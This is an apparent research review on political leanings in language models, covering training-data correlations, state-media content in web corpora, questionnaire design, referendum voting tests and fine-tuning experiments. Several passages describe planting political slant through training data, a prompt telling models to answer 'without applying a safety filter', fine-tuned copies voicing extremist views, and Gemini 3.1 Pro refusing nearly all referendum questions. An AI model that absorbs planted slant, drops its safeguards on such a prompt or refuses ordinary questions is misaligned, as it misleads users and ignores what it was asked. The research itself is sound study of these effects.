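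Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and opinions is largely in place by the end of pretraining. The base version of Olmo 3 already took the same sides as the later versions, and the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence about which sides the model takes but much weaker evidence about how strongly it takes them, because base models often fail to answer a questionnaire properly, which makes their stances look faint. Fine-tuning could have made Olmo 3's opinions more extreme, or only made the model better at stating opinions it had already absorbed.

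### A different result from the Supreme Court

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models' opinions are closer to those in their training text or to the public's. They used an existing survey of Americans' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases. One case was about whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during COVID-19. The Court sided with the churches, as did 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. The researchers put each question to eight models 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often each model agreed with the Court.

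To find opinions in the training data, the researchers searched five pretraining collections for keywords and the names of the parties to each case. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. For the religious gatherings case, the search of Dolma, the pretraining collection for the first Olmo models, returned 96 documents with an average rating of 3.57, slightly in favor of the decision. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human annotators' ratings, which is reasonably good but leaves room for error.

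Two versions of the first Olmo had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma across the 32 cases. Most models had no significant correlation with the public as a whole, with Democrats or with Republicans. In a test for comparing two correlations that share the same model's answers, both Olmo versions and GPT-4o were significantly closer to Dolma and two similar collections than to any of the groups surveyed. But Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a collection resembling its training data and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match its own collections at all.

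GPT-4o is an odd member of the first group because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. The model's similarity to Dolma suggests that these correlations reflect something common to large collections of web text, rather than the particular documents a model was trained on.

The two studies broadly agree on pretraining but appear to conflict on post-training, because Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Olmo's opinions and the data used for its supervised fine-tuning or its preference training. The most likely reason is the small number of cases they could test. Their search found relevant fine-tuning documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and relevant preference data for only 10. With ten cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a correlation as strong as the highest one with Dolma would have been borderline.

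The studies also differ in how specific their questions are. Fine-tuning examples that praise renewable energy or equal treatment can set a model's general direction on eight broad issues without mentioning whether police may follow a suspect into a garage, the subject of one of the 32 cases. A model might apply its general outlook to that question, but a keyword search would find no document that explains its answer. Olmo 3 is also a later model with different post-training data.

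Preference data pose a problem for both methods, because the model learns from the difference between two answers. If both answers in a pair lean left, training on the pair does not necessarily move the model left, even when there are many such pairs. The model can move right if raters keep choosing the answer that concedes more to conservatives, even when both answers are neutral in tone. A count of left-leaning documents will miss this unless it compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

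### State media and experiments that change the data

The best way to establish cause would be to train several models from scratch on different mixes of political text and compare their answers. That is extremely expensive, so researchers have usually continued pretraining a finished model on selected text, as Feng, Park and colleagues did in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as showing that models reflect the political biases of their pretraining text and carry them into other tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

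In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first established that Chinese state media reaches training data. They compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text, with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. About 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

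The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web text. They gave every version ordinary post-training in English and asked it about Chinese leaders and institutions. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random web text said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no and called the country a democracy.

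Because the two sets of news covered the same subjects over the same period, the difference between them must come largely from how the articles were written. This is causal evidence, which the correlations cannot provide, and it shows that a slant acquired in pretraining can survive post-training. But 6,400 articles might not have the same effect on a model's views on abortion. Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to offset the new articles, which came at the end of pretraining instead of being scattered among trillions of other tokens. The 80% figure also measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so it too cannot show whether the model became more or less extreme than the articles.

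The amount of state media in a model's training data depends heavily on the language. Li and colleagues traced outlets from 136 countries in FineWeb, a widely used family of web collections. They counted both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Together these made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, but they supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Among the English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump after 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that anyone able to post on public discussion pages, not just a government, could plant material in future training data.

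These differences between languages could produce a gap between groups of users even if a model never learned anything about their politics. In Llama 2, the scripted articles had a stronger effect on answers in Chinese than on answers in languages with a different writing system. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, the less free the press was, the more favourable the answers about the government tended to be in the country's own language compared with English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers about the war in Ukraine also differed by language, in line with public opinion and votes at the United Nations. Training data are a plausible cause, but to confirm this, researchers would have to alter the training texts in each language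 and see whether the answers change.

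## Questionnaires and open-ended tests of models

Most claims about a language model's politics are based on its answers to questionnaires written for people. The results depend on the model, but also on how researchers word the questions, which answers they allow and how they score the responses. These choices explain much of the disagreement about whether models lean left and whether more capable ones lean further left.

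### From a prompt to a score

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models on 89 political statements. Some came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and the rest from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning in different words and one from the opposite political side. The researchers combined each version with ten openings, including "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and a blank one, to make 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on every model and collected 88,110 answers.

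Only one opening asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The others let the model write freely, so the researchers trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers to label the rest as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They discarded answers that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, which made up about a third of the data.

The score starts with a separate figure for each political side:

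bias towards a side = share of answers agreeing with its statements − share disagreeing.

Neutral answers count in the total and unrelated ones do not. The overall slant is then

(bias towards the right − bias towards the left) ÷ 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, for a left bias of 0.6. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right bias is −0.2 and its slant is −0.4.

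A model that agrees with everything scores zero because its two biases cancel out, so the formula keeps a habit of agreeing from looking like an ideology. But a model that answers at random or always gives a neutral answer also scores zero.

This ambiguity affects the study's main result. The base models scored close to zero, while the instruct versions in all three open model families leaned left. No model clearly leaned right, and even the most slanted scored only about halfway to the far left. The base models' scores were the least certain. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing with one opening and strongly right-wing with another, so its average near zero probably reflects erratic answers more than balanced ones. The study is good evidence that instruct models give left-leaning answers more consistently than base models do, but weaker evidence that post-training created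 the lean, especially since the base version of Olmo 3 already took the same sides as its later versions.

### Problems with the Political Compass

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the respondent on an economic axis and a social axis, both running from −10 to +10. The publisher has documented little about how it chose or tested the propositions, and some, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no obvious connection to left and right.

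Faulborn and colleagues found that, compared with the World Values Survey, the compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall lean and the cultural lean of several other models. But the two tests put roughly 80% of pairs of models in the same order on cultural questions and 85% on economic ones. The compass is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far left any of them is.

The choice of items can also change the result on a single topic. GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass proposition that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Plenty of voters hold both views, but a test with only one of these items would measure only one of them.

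In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 random sets of answers to the compass website and recorded the scores to find out how it weighs each answer. They worked out that a respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into the authoritarian range. Language models often favour an option because of its position or letter, and this bias can look like a political view. To account for this, the researchers reversed the order of the options and their labels and averaged the results.

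Random answers give an average score of zero over many runs, but the economic score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A single score of −2 or +2 is therefore weak evidence of a political leaning. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the left-leaning result in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), where 24 models averaged −3.69.

### Do larger models lean further left?

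Two older papers shaped expectations on this question. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that more RLHF training led models to express stronger political views, and that larger models were more sycophantic. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income Americans. Faulborn and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models is consistent with these findings, but GPT-4, also trained with RLHF, came out near the centre, while the older GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, so more post-training evidently doesn't always increase slant.

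Studies disagree on the effect of model size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) both found that larger models leaned further left. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, found no such pattern in environmental attitudes. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which examined summaries of political news, found that the pattern varied by model family.

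| Study | Models | Test | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exler and colleagues | 7 open models | German voting quiz, in German and English | Further left |
| *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* | 7 open instruct models | Political Compass, 14 languages | Further left |
| Debevc and colleagues | 8 instruct models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3) | Political Compass, 14 languages | Further left, with more consistent answers |
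| Faulborn and colleagues | 11 models, open and commercial | Political Compass and World Values Survey | Little effect within instruct families |
| Kunkel and colleagues | 31 models | Environmental attitudes | No systematic link |
| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | Families including Gemma 3 and Llama 3 | News summaries | Gemma 3 moves right, Llama 3 barely changes |

Exler and colleagues used the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting quiz. They measured how closely a model's answers matched those of each party in parliament, divided the seats of an imaginary parliament among the parties in proportion to those matches, and took the average position of the seats. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%.

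These percentages understate the lean, because every party gets seats even when the model mostly disagrees with it. If a model always agreed with the party furthest to the left, and agreed with the other four, from left to right, 70%, 70%, 40% and 30% of the time, it would score only 27% to the left. The paper's comparison with the actual parliament, which comes out 37% to the right, is misleading because voters can leave a party they dislike with no seats, which almost never happens under this formula.

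Debevc and colleagues offer a good explanation of why size seems to matter. The smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion weights) looked centrist only because its answers had no detectable political direction. The researchers checked how often a model's most likely answer to each proposition pointed in the libertarian-left direction, where chance would give 50%. On economic questions, the smallest Gemma 3 scored 50% and the largest (27 billion weights) scored 71%. Qwen 3 rose from 55% to 67% with size, and social questions showed the same pattern.

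Larger models were more consistent, but their answers were not steadily more extreme. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma chose a "strongly" option on 79% of economic items, while the 4-billion and 27-billion models each did so on 61%. Even the largest Gemma gave right-leaning answers to almost three in ten economic questions.

The same process may explain part of the result in *Large Means Left*, since random answers would match every German party about equally and also score near zero. It could also explain why Faulborn and colleagues saw little effect of size. They compared only two sizes in each of two model families, and they discarded unclear answers, which may have removed much of the small models' confusion.

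If greater size mainly removes noise, slant should stop growing once models answer coherently. Some evidence supports this. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire between January 2025 and March 2026. In 12 pairs of older and newer models, the newer model was further left in six and further right in six. Twelve pairs could easily miss a modest trend, but this result does not support the idea that each new generation leans further left. Barmettler also cites a finding by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, that size did not predict a model's position.

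### How flagship models vote in real referendums

Barmettler's questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and 184 elected members of the National Council had also answered it. The 66 models clustered to the left of the parliament's average. They agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

The models also gave similar answers to one another. Leading models from 19 families, including Chinese and Western ones, had an average agreement of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians of the same party. Someone who consulted two of these models on these questions would therefore hear less disagreement, on average, than someone who consulted two politicians from one party.

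Barmettler then asked nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, giving them the official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given the short German summaries, so the main analysis covers the other eight. Most of these agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties than with the left. They agreed with the Centre party 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

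Barmettler's explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific policies. That may be right, but the questionnaire also asked about specific policies, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The referendum test also offered two answers instead of four, and compared models with official party recommendations instead of individual politicians. Barmettler shows that the change from four answers to two could not alone reverse the pattern.

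A more serious concern is that the models may have memorised the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the result in 47 of the 48 votes. Contrary to what Barmettler argues, memorisation might explain the agreement with centre parties. A model that had memorised every result would agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre. Agreement with the outcome did not fall significantly for votes held after a model's release, but for Llama 4 and Command A that check relied on only eight later votes each.

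Grok voted yes in only three of 48 votes, and Mistral in only eight. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative choice. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects almost everything will appear further right even if it favors neither side.

### Existing policies and new ones

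A preference for existing policy would explain those votes. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for this preference directly in a University of Waterloo study, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 scenarios in which a policy had both a benefit and a drawback. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in total.

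On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. In one scenario, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommended against the pause. When the pause was already in force and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot recommended keeping it. Two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating.

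This habit can make a model's apparent political slant depend on the country. A model that always prefers existing policy would look right-wing when it opposed introducing a wealth tax in a country without one, and left-wing when it opposed abolishing the tax in a country that has one. Reversing the wording of the questions, as Faulborn and colleagues did, would not remove the problem, because the model would then agree with leaving the tax as it is. Researchers would have to vary which policy is already in force.

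Some of the apparent caution may also be a preference for the word "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, and that the models' answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice. In Barmettler's referendums, "no" always meant rejecting the proposal, so the votes alone cannot separate caution from a preference for "no". In the wind-turbine example, too, "no" left things unchanged both times. Asking whether to keep the pause, as well as whether to repeal it, would help to distinguish the two.

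### Changes of wording and language

Small changes to a prompt can substantially change a model's score. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt wording significantly affected every tested model's score on a second political quiz, while settings such as temperature did not. Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". On a scale from 0 to 3, this instruction raised average agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 points and with the astrology item by 1.20. The increase on astrology suggests that the models were following the instruction rather than revealing a hidden ideology.

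Comparisons between models are more stable than individual scores, since a model's score can shift with the wording and still stay to the left of another model's. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) in which the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing for less than 2%.

From 30,990 responses by six leading models, Törnberg and Schimmel concluded that standard tests partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the person it infers is testing it. Even when the prompt contains no information about the user, a left-leaning score may therefore partly reflect the model's inference that the questioner is a left-leaning researcher.

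The language of a question affects some models' answers more than others'. On Swiss referendum questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama 4 and 50% for Mistral. Llama 4 answered yes 54% of the time in French and 94% in Italian. These differences did not match the voting differences between German- and French-speaking cantons, so they seem to reflect uneven language processing more than imitation of local opinion.

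When a model handles some languages less well than others, the results can look like ideological differences. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's economic score on the political compass was −2.38 in Urdu and +2.88 in Balochi, a language with much less text online. Guessing could plausibly produce either score in a single run, so these scores don't establish that the model leans left in Urdu and right in Balochi.

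Other language effects do follow political lines. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 mostly international disputes. They tested whether the models' stances changed in response to opposing arguments, arguments for both sides, reversed questions and other languages. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In the rest, changing the prompt's language was the most effective way to shift it, and models tended to favour the country whose language was used. A Greek and a Turk asking about the Aegean islands in their own languages could therefore receive answers further apart than if both had asked in English.

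Alali and colleagues also report that the models almost always took a side. But many of their prompts asked which side was justified and ended with the names of the two countries in brackets, which made it hard to answer neutrally.

### Why forced choices and open answers disagree

A forced-choice test turns a weak tendency into a definite answer. Suppose a model that can write freely gives a balanced answer to 80% of political questions and takes the left-wing side on the other 20%. By Faulborn and colleagues' formula, its slant is −0.2. If a questionnaire forbids balanced answers and the model picks the left-wing option every time, its slant becomes −1. Both scores are correct, but the −1 applies only when the model has to choose, and users would mostly read the kind of answers that produced the −0.2.

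The difference does not always go in that direction. Faulborn and colleagues found that asking for a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores considerably, but in no regular pattern. Röttger and colleagues (2024) had also found that forced and open answers differed. Forced-choice tests pick up preferences for particular letters or positions, whereas open answers let a model qualify a statement or reject its premise.

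Debevc and colleagues compared the formats by having models write an answer in English before choosing an option. This ordinary chat format moved the average score about 0.7 points further left and about 0.7 points further libertarian, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no change. Separately, Qwen 3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking first, moved the economic score 0.33 points left and made it vary less from prompt to prompt. The model ran at different temperatures with and without reasoning, so reasoning may not have caused these changes.

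Forced choices are still a fair test of some uses, such as recommending a candidate or deciding whether a post is hate speech, where a model has to commit itself. For a user who wants an issue explained, the selection of arguments matters more. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measures which arguments eight models raised, which they put first and how much they elaborated on each. All eight leaned libertarian-left on all three measures, so the lean is not just a product of forced-choice questionnaires. But the size of the lean depended on the measure, and the rankings of the models agreed only partly, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.81. A *Washington Post* analysis of chatbots' answers on controversial issues found larger differences between products. According to the summary in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning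 arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

Open-ended tests need a person or another model to judge the answers, and the judge's own slant can affect the results. These tests also cannot show whether a model that gives balanced answers has an internal preference, which Tam's internal tests were designed to investigate. Companies that test their own models for bias face the same choice between questionnaires and open-ended tests.

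*When Bigger Isn't Better* gives a very different picture from another open-ended task, in which models summarised balanced sets of political news. If the summaries had kept that balance, a third of the output would have been centrist, but the actual share was between 4% and 22%. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, including Llama 3, whose output was 50% to 56% right-leaning. Only the smaller Qwen 2.5 models stood out for leaning left. Whichever side gained, the loss of centrist content would make the news look more divided than it did in the original articles. The measured size of this effect depends on how well the study's labels identify centrist text, because a labelling method that rarely chooses "centre" would make almost any summary look polarised.

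## Experiments that fine-tune models and look inside them

A questionnaire records a finished model's answers but not what caused them. To study causes, researchers train a model further on data they have chosen and compare it with the original. With open models, they can also read the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and change some to see whether the answer changes.

### Training on one side's economics

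Early experiments deliberately made models partisan. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) started with posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They had a larger model turn the posts into questions, each with a preferred answer from the chosen side and a rejected answer that opposed it. They then trained left- and right-leaning versions of two small open models on these pairs with DPO. In one right-wing pair about reliable sources, the preferred answer named the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected answer named the *New York Times* and the BBC.

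Anyone who read those data could guess their purpose. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether harmless-looking data could have a similar effect. They had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical questions about economics. For example, when the question is what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-leaning one stresses that capital income is concentrated at the top, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The instructions banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. They reviewed every answer and then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets.

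They asked each copy about ten other subjects and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). From these scores they calculated two measures:

- **Breadth** is the range of topics, absent from the training data, on which the fine-tuned model's average score reliably differs from the original model's.
- **Amplification** is the shift in score after fine-tuning minus the shift from few-shot prompting, in which the original model gets five of the training examples in its instructions and no further training.

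All three copies shifted reliably on all ten subjects, so the shift was as broad as the test could measure. In the table, negative numbers are shifts to the right. The amplification columns come from a separate set of answers.

| Topic | Shift, right-wing data | Shift, left-wing data | Shift, balanced data | Amplification, right-wing data | Amplification, left-wing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
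| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.04 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.23 | +0.10 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
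| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The original GPT-4.1 scored about 0.65 on criminal justice. After training on economics alone, the right-wing copy scored about 0.33 and the left-wing copy about 0.85. The right-wing copy's score moved at least as far on criminal justice as on the economics questions that the researchers held back from training, where it changed by −0.23.

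Everyday preferences, such as choices about shopping and food, also shifted, while answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely did. Asked whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original model chose "right" 45% of the time, the right-wing copy 49% and the left-wing copy 36%. That choice has nothing to do with political belief, so some of the shift on non-political questions may come from associations between words.

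Graham and colleagues use "amplification" to compare two ways of using the same examples. This comparison does not measure whether the model became more extreme than the answers it learned from. It also depends on how the prompted model behaves. On criminal justice, five right-wing examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left, which accounts for about a quarter of the −0.42.

The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as an inexpensive way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. On every topic, prompting with left-wing examples produced much of the shift that fine-tuning did. With right-wing examples, the average shift over five random draws was never larger than 0.08 outside economics, and on some topics it was to the left. A developer who relied on prompting would have missed most of the effect of fine-tuning on right-wing data. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may be why prompting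 worked better with left-wing examples.

Other training sets had similar but smaller effects. Rewriting the economics answers in a chatty style reduced the average shift from 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-wing data and 0.16 for the left-wing data. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, moved the model about 90% as far left as the left-wing economics answers did. Question-and-answer pages by conservative and progressive think tanks moved it 0.07 right and 0.11 left, respectively, so the effect does not require AI-written text. But those pages were openly political, and some covered the same subjects as the test.

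The choice of judge made little difference, since three other models rescored the answers and their results correlated at 0.98 or higher with the original results. The change was smaller on the American survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. The original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', while the right-wing copy's were almost equally close to both. A clear shift to the right can therefore leave a model near the middle of public opinion, depending on where it started.

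### Balanced data also moved the model

Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 an average of 0.05 to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced answers about economics lean right compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Another possibility is that further training of almost any kind weakens the tendencies a model learned in post-training, including its political ones.

The extreme answers fit the second explanation better. Asked leading questions, some right-wing copies repeated pseudoscientific claims about race and intelligence, and some left-wing copies defended political violence. On 85 prompts that invited extreme right-wing views, the original model scored 0.14 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, the right-wing copy 0.40 and the balanced copy 0.29. Balanced text therefore raised the score more than half as much as right-wing text did. On 85 prompts that invited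 extreme left-wing views, the original scored 0.11, the left-wing copy 0.37 and the right-wing copy 0.31. Weaker safeguards would explain why the right-wing copy also became more extreme on left-wing prompts, which a latent right-wing ideology would not.

A replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, gave similar results. In open answers, the left-wing data moved the model 0.09 to the left and the right-wing data moved it 0.04 to the right, but the balanced data also moved it 0.06 to the right. The effect of right-wing economics therefore couldn't be distinguished from the effect of economics in general. A forced-choice test put the three fine-tuned copies in the expected order, with the balanced copy between the other two.

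In another test, the researchers diluted the slant by adding 200 general questions, such as coding requests, to the 200 economics questions and training GPT-4.1 again. The average right-wing shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02, while the left-wing shift halved to 0.10 and remained reliable on all ten topics. The original GPT-4.1 had written the answers to the general questions, so half the data trained the model to keep behaving as before. That would favour its existing lean, which may explain why the left-wing shift shrank less.

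### Sports teams and politically neutral text

Two other experiments seem to contradict the idea that slanted data produce a matching ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, each on about 100 one-line answers to a question about its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

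Terry had the original model and its two fine-tuned copies rate nine political items from 0 to 9. The two copies gave similar ratings on most items. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion. The original put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine items, while the copies spread theirs over several ratings. The copies occasionally gave a radical rating, such as 1 for gay marriage, which the original almost always rated 9.

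These ratings were weak evidence of new convictions. When Terry asked for reasons, some answers supported the low rating for gay marriage, others gave 9 as the correct rating, and one described marriage equality as a basic human right. The coastal copy's explanation for a rating on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to express opinions at all, which the original usually declined to do, or may have just made it less coherent.

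*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that it made no difference whether the fine-tuning data was political. The study fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising text or answering questions. It ran 2,693 Political Compass tests on the original models and the fine-tuned copies. Neutral data changed a model's economic or social score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political data did so in 24.

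Counts of significant changes leave out their size and direction, so two datasets could both count as changing a score even if one moved it left and the other right. The study's political datasets were also chosen for their subject rather than for a consistent stance. A model can learn to summarise articles about politics without learning to agree with them.

The choice of test matters too. Graham and colleagues tested their copies of GPT-4.1 with the Political Compass, open-ended questions, and pairs of left- and right-leaning answers to choose between.

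| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average shift in open answers | Left-leaning option chosen | Political Compass, economic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 70% | −8.4 |
| Right-wing data | −0.20 | 42% | −4.0 |
| Balanced data | −0.05 | 59% | −3.5 |
| Left-wing data | +0.20 | 86% | −10.0 |

Right-wing data moved the model's open answers four times as far as balanced data did, but balanced data moved its compass score slightly further. Someone who saw only the compass scores for those two copies would also conclude that the content of the data made no difference.

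The results make more sense if fine-tuning has two effects. Further training of any kind can change a model's scores in ways that have little to do with the content of the training data, and consistently one-sided data also push the model toward that side. The balanced copy gives a rough estimate of the first effect. Relative to that copy, the push in open answers is 0.15 to the right or 0.25 to the left. The factor analysis could not separate the two effects, and in Terry's experiment the general disturbance may have hidden any push. Graham and colleagues' economics copies stayed within one percentage point of the original model on a test of school mathematics, so fine-tuning had not broadly degraded their performance.

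But subject matter alone cannot explain why training on sports teams had no consistent effect, because training on music did have one. Graham and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that preferred country music to hip-hop and similar genres. This copy moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. The difference is likely due in part to the music answers including reasons, such as a wish for lyrics that "aren't filthy", which reveal more about the speaker than a team's name does. The model's pretraining text may also link music to politics more strongly than it links sports teams to politics. Researchers could test these explanations by training separate copies of one model, with the same settings, on music, sports teams and something politically meaningless, such as favourite colours.

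### How a stance spreads from one topic to another

Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. A copy trained to talk about classical music like a snobbish professor gave right-leaning answers about personal relationships but left-leaning ones about the environment. This mixture fits better with the model imitating a particular kind of person than with it adopting a party's platform.

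Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in a model's neurons, the units in each layer that output a number for every token. For each of six topics, including crime, race and the economy, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each of four open models. They then listed the neurons whose output differed most between the two copies, about 5% of the total. Most of these neurons appeared on all six lists. The researchers called these general political neurons and the rest topic-specific.

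To test whether these neurons affect the answers, the researchers took the general neurons' outputs from a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it was writing. Its answers moved right on every topic. Doing the same with topic-specific neurons moved the answers mainly on the matching topic.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen, so that training could not change them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spillover onto other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, measured on stance scores that run from −1 to 1. Freezing the same number of random neurons did not reduce it. The paper describes the improvement as about 20%, which matches the 0.21 drop in the score, but that drop is a third of the original spillover. The other two-thirds occurred without any change to the general neurons.

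This test exaggerates how partisan the models would normally be, as forced-choice tests do, because its prompts asked for answers with a political leaning and the judge had to label every answer left or right.

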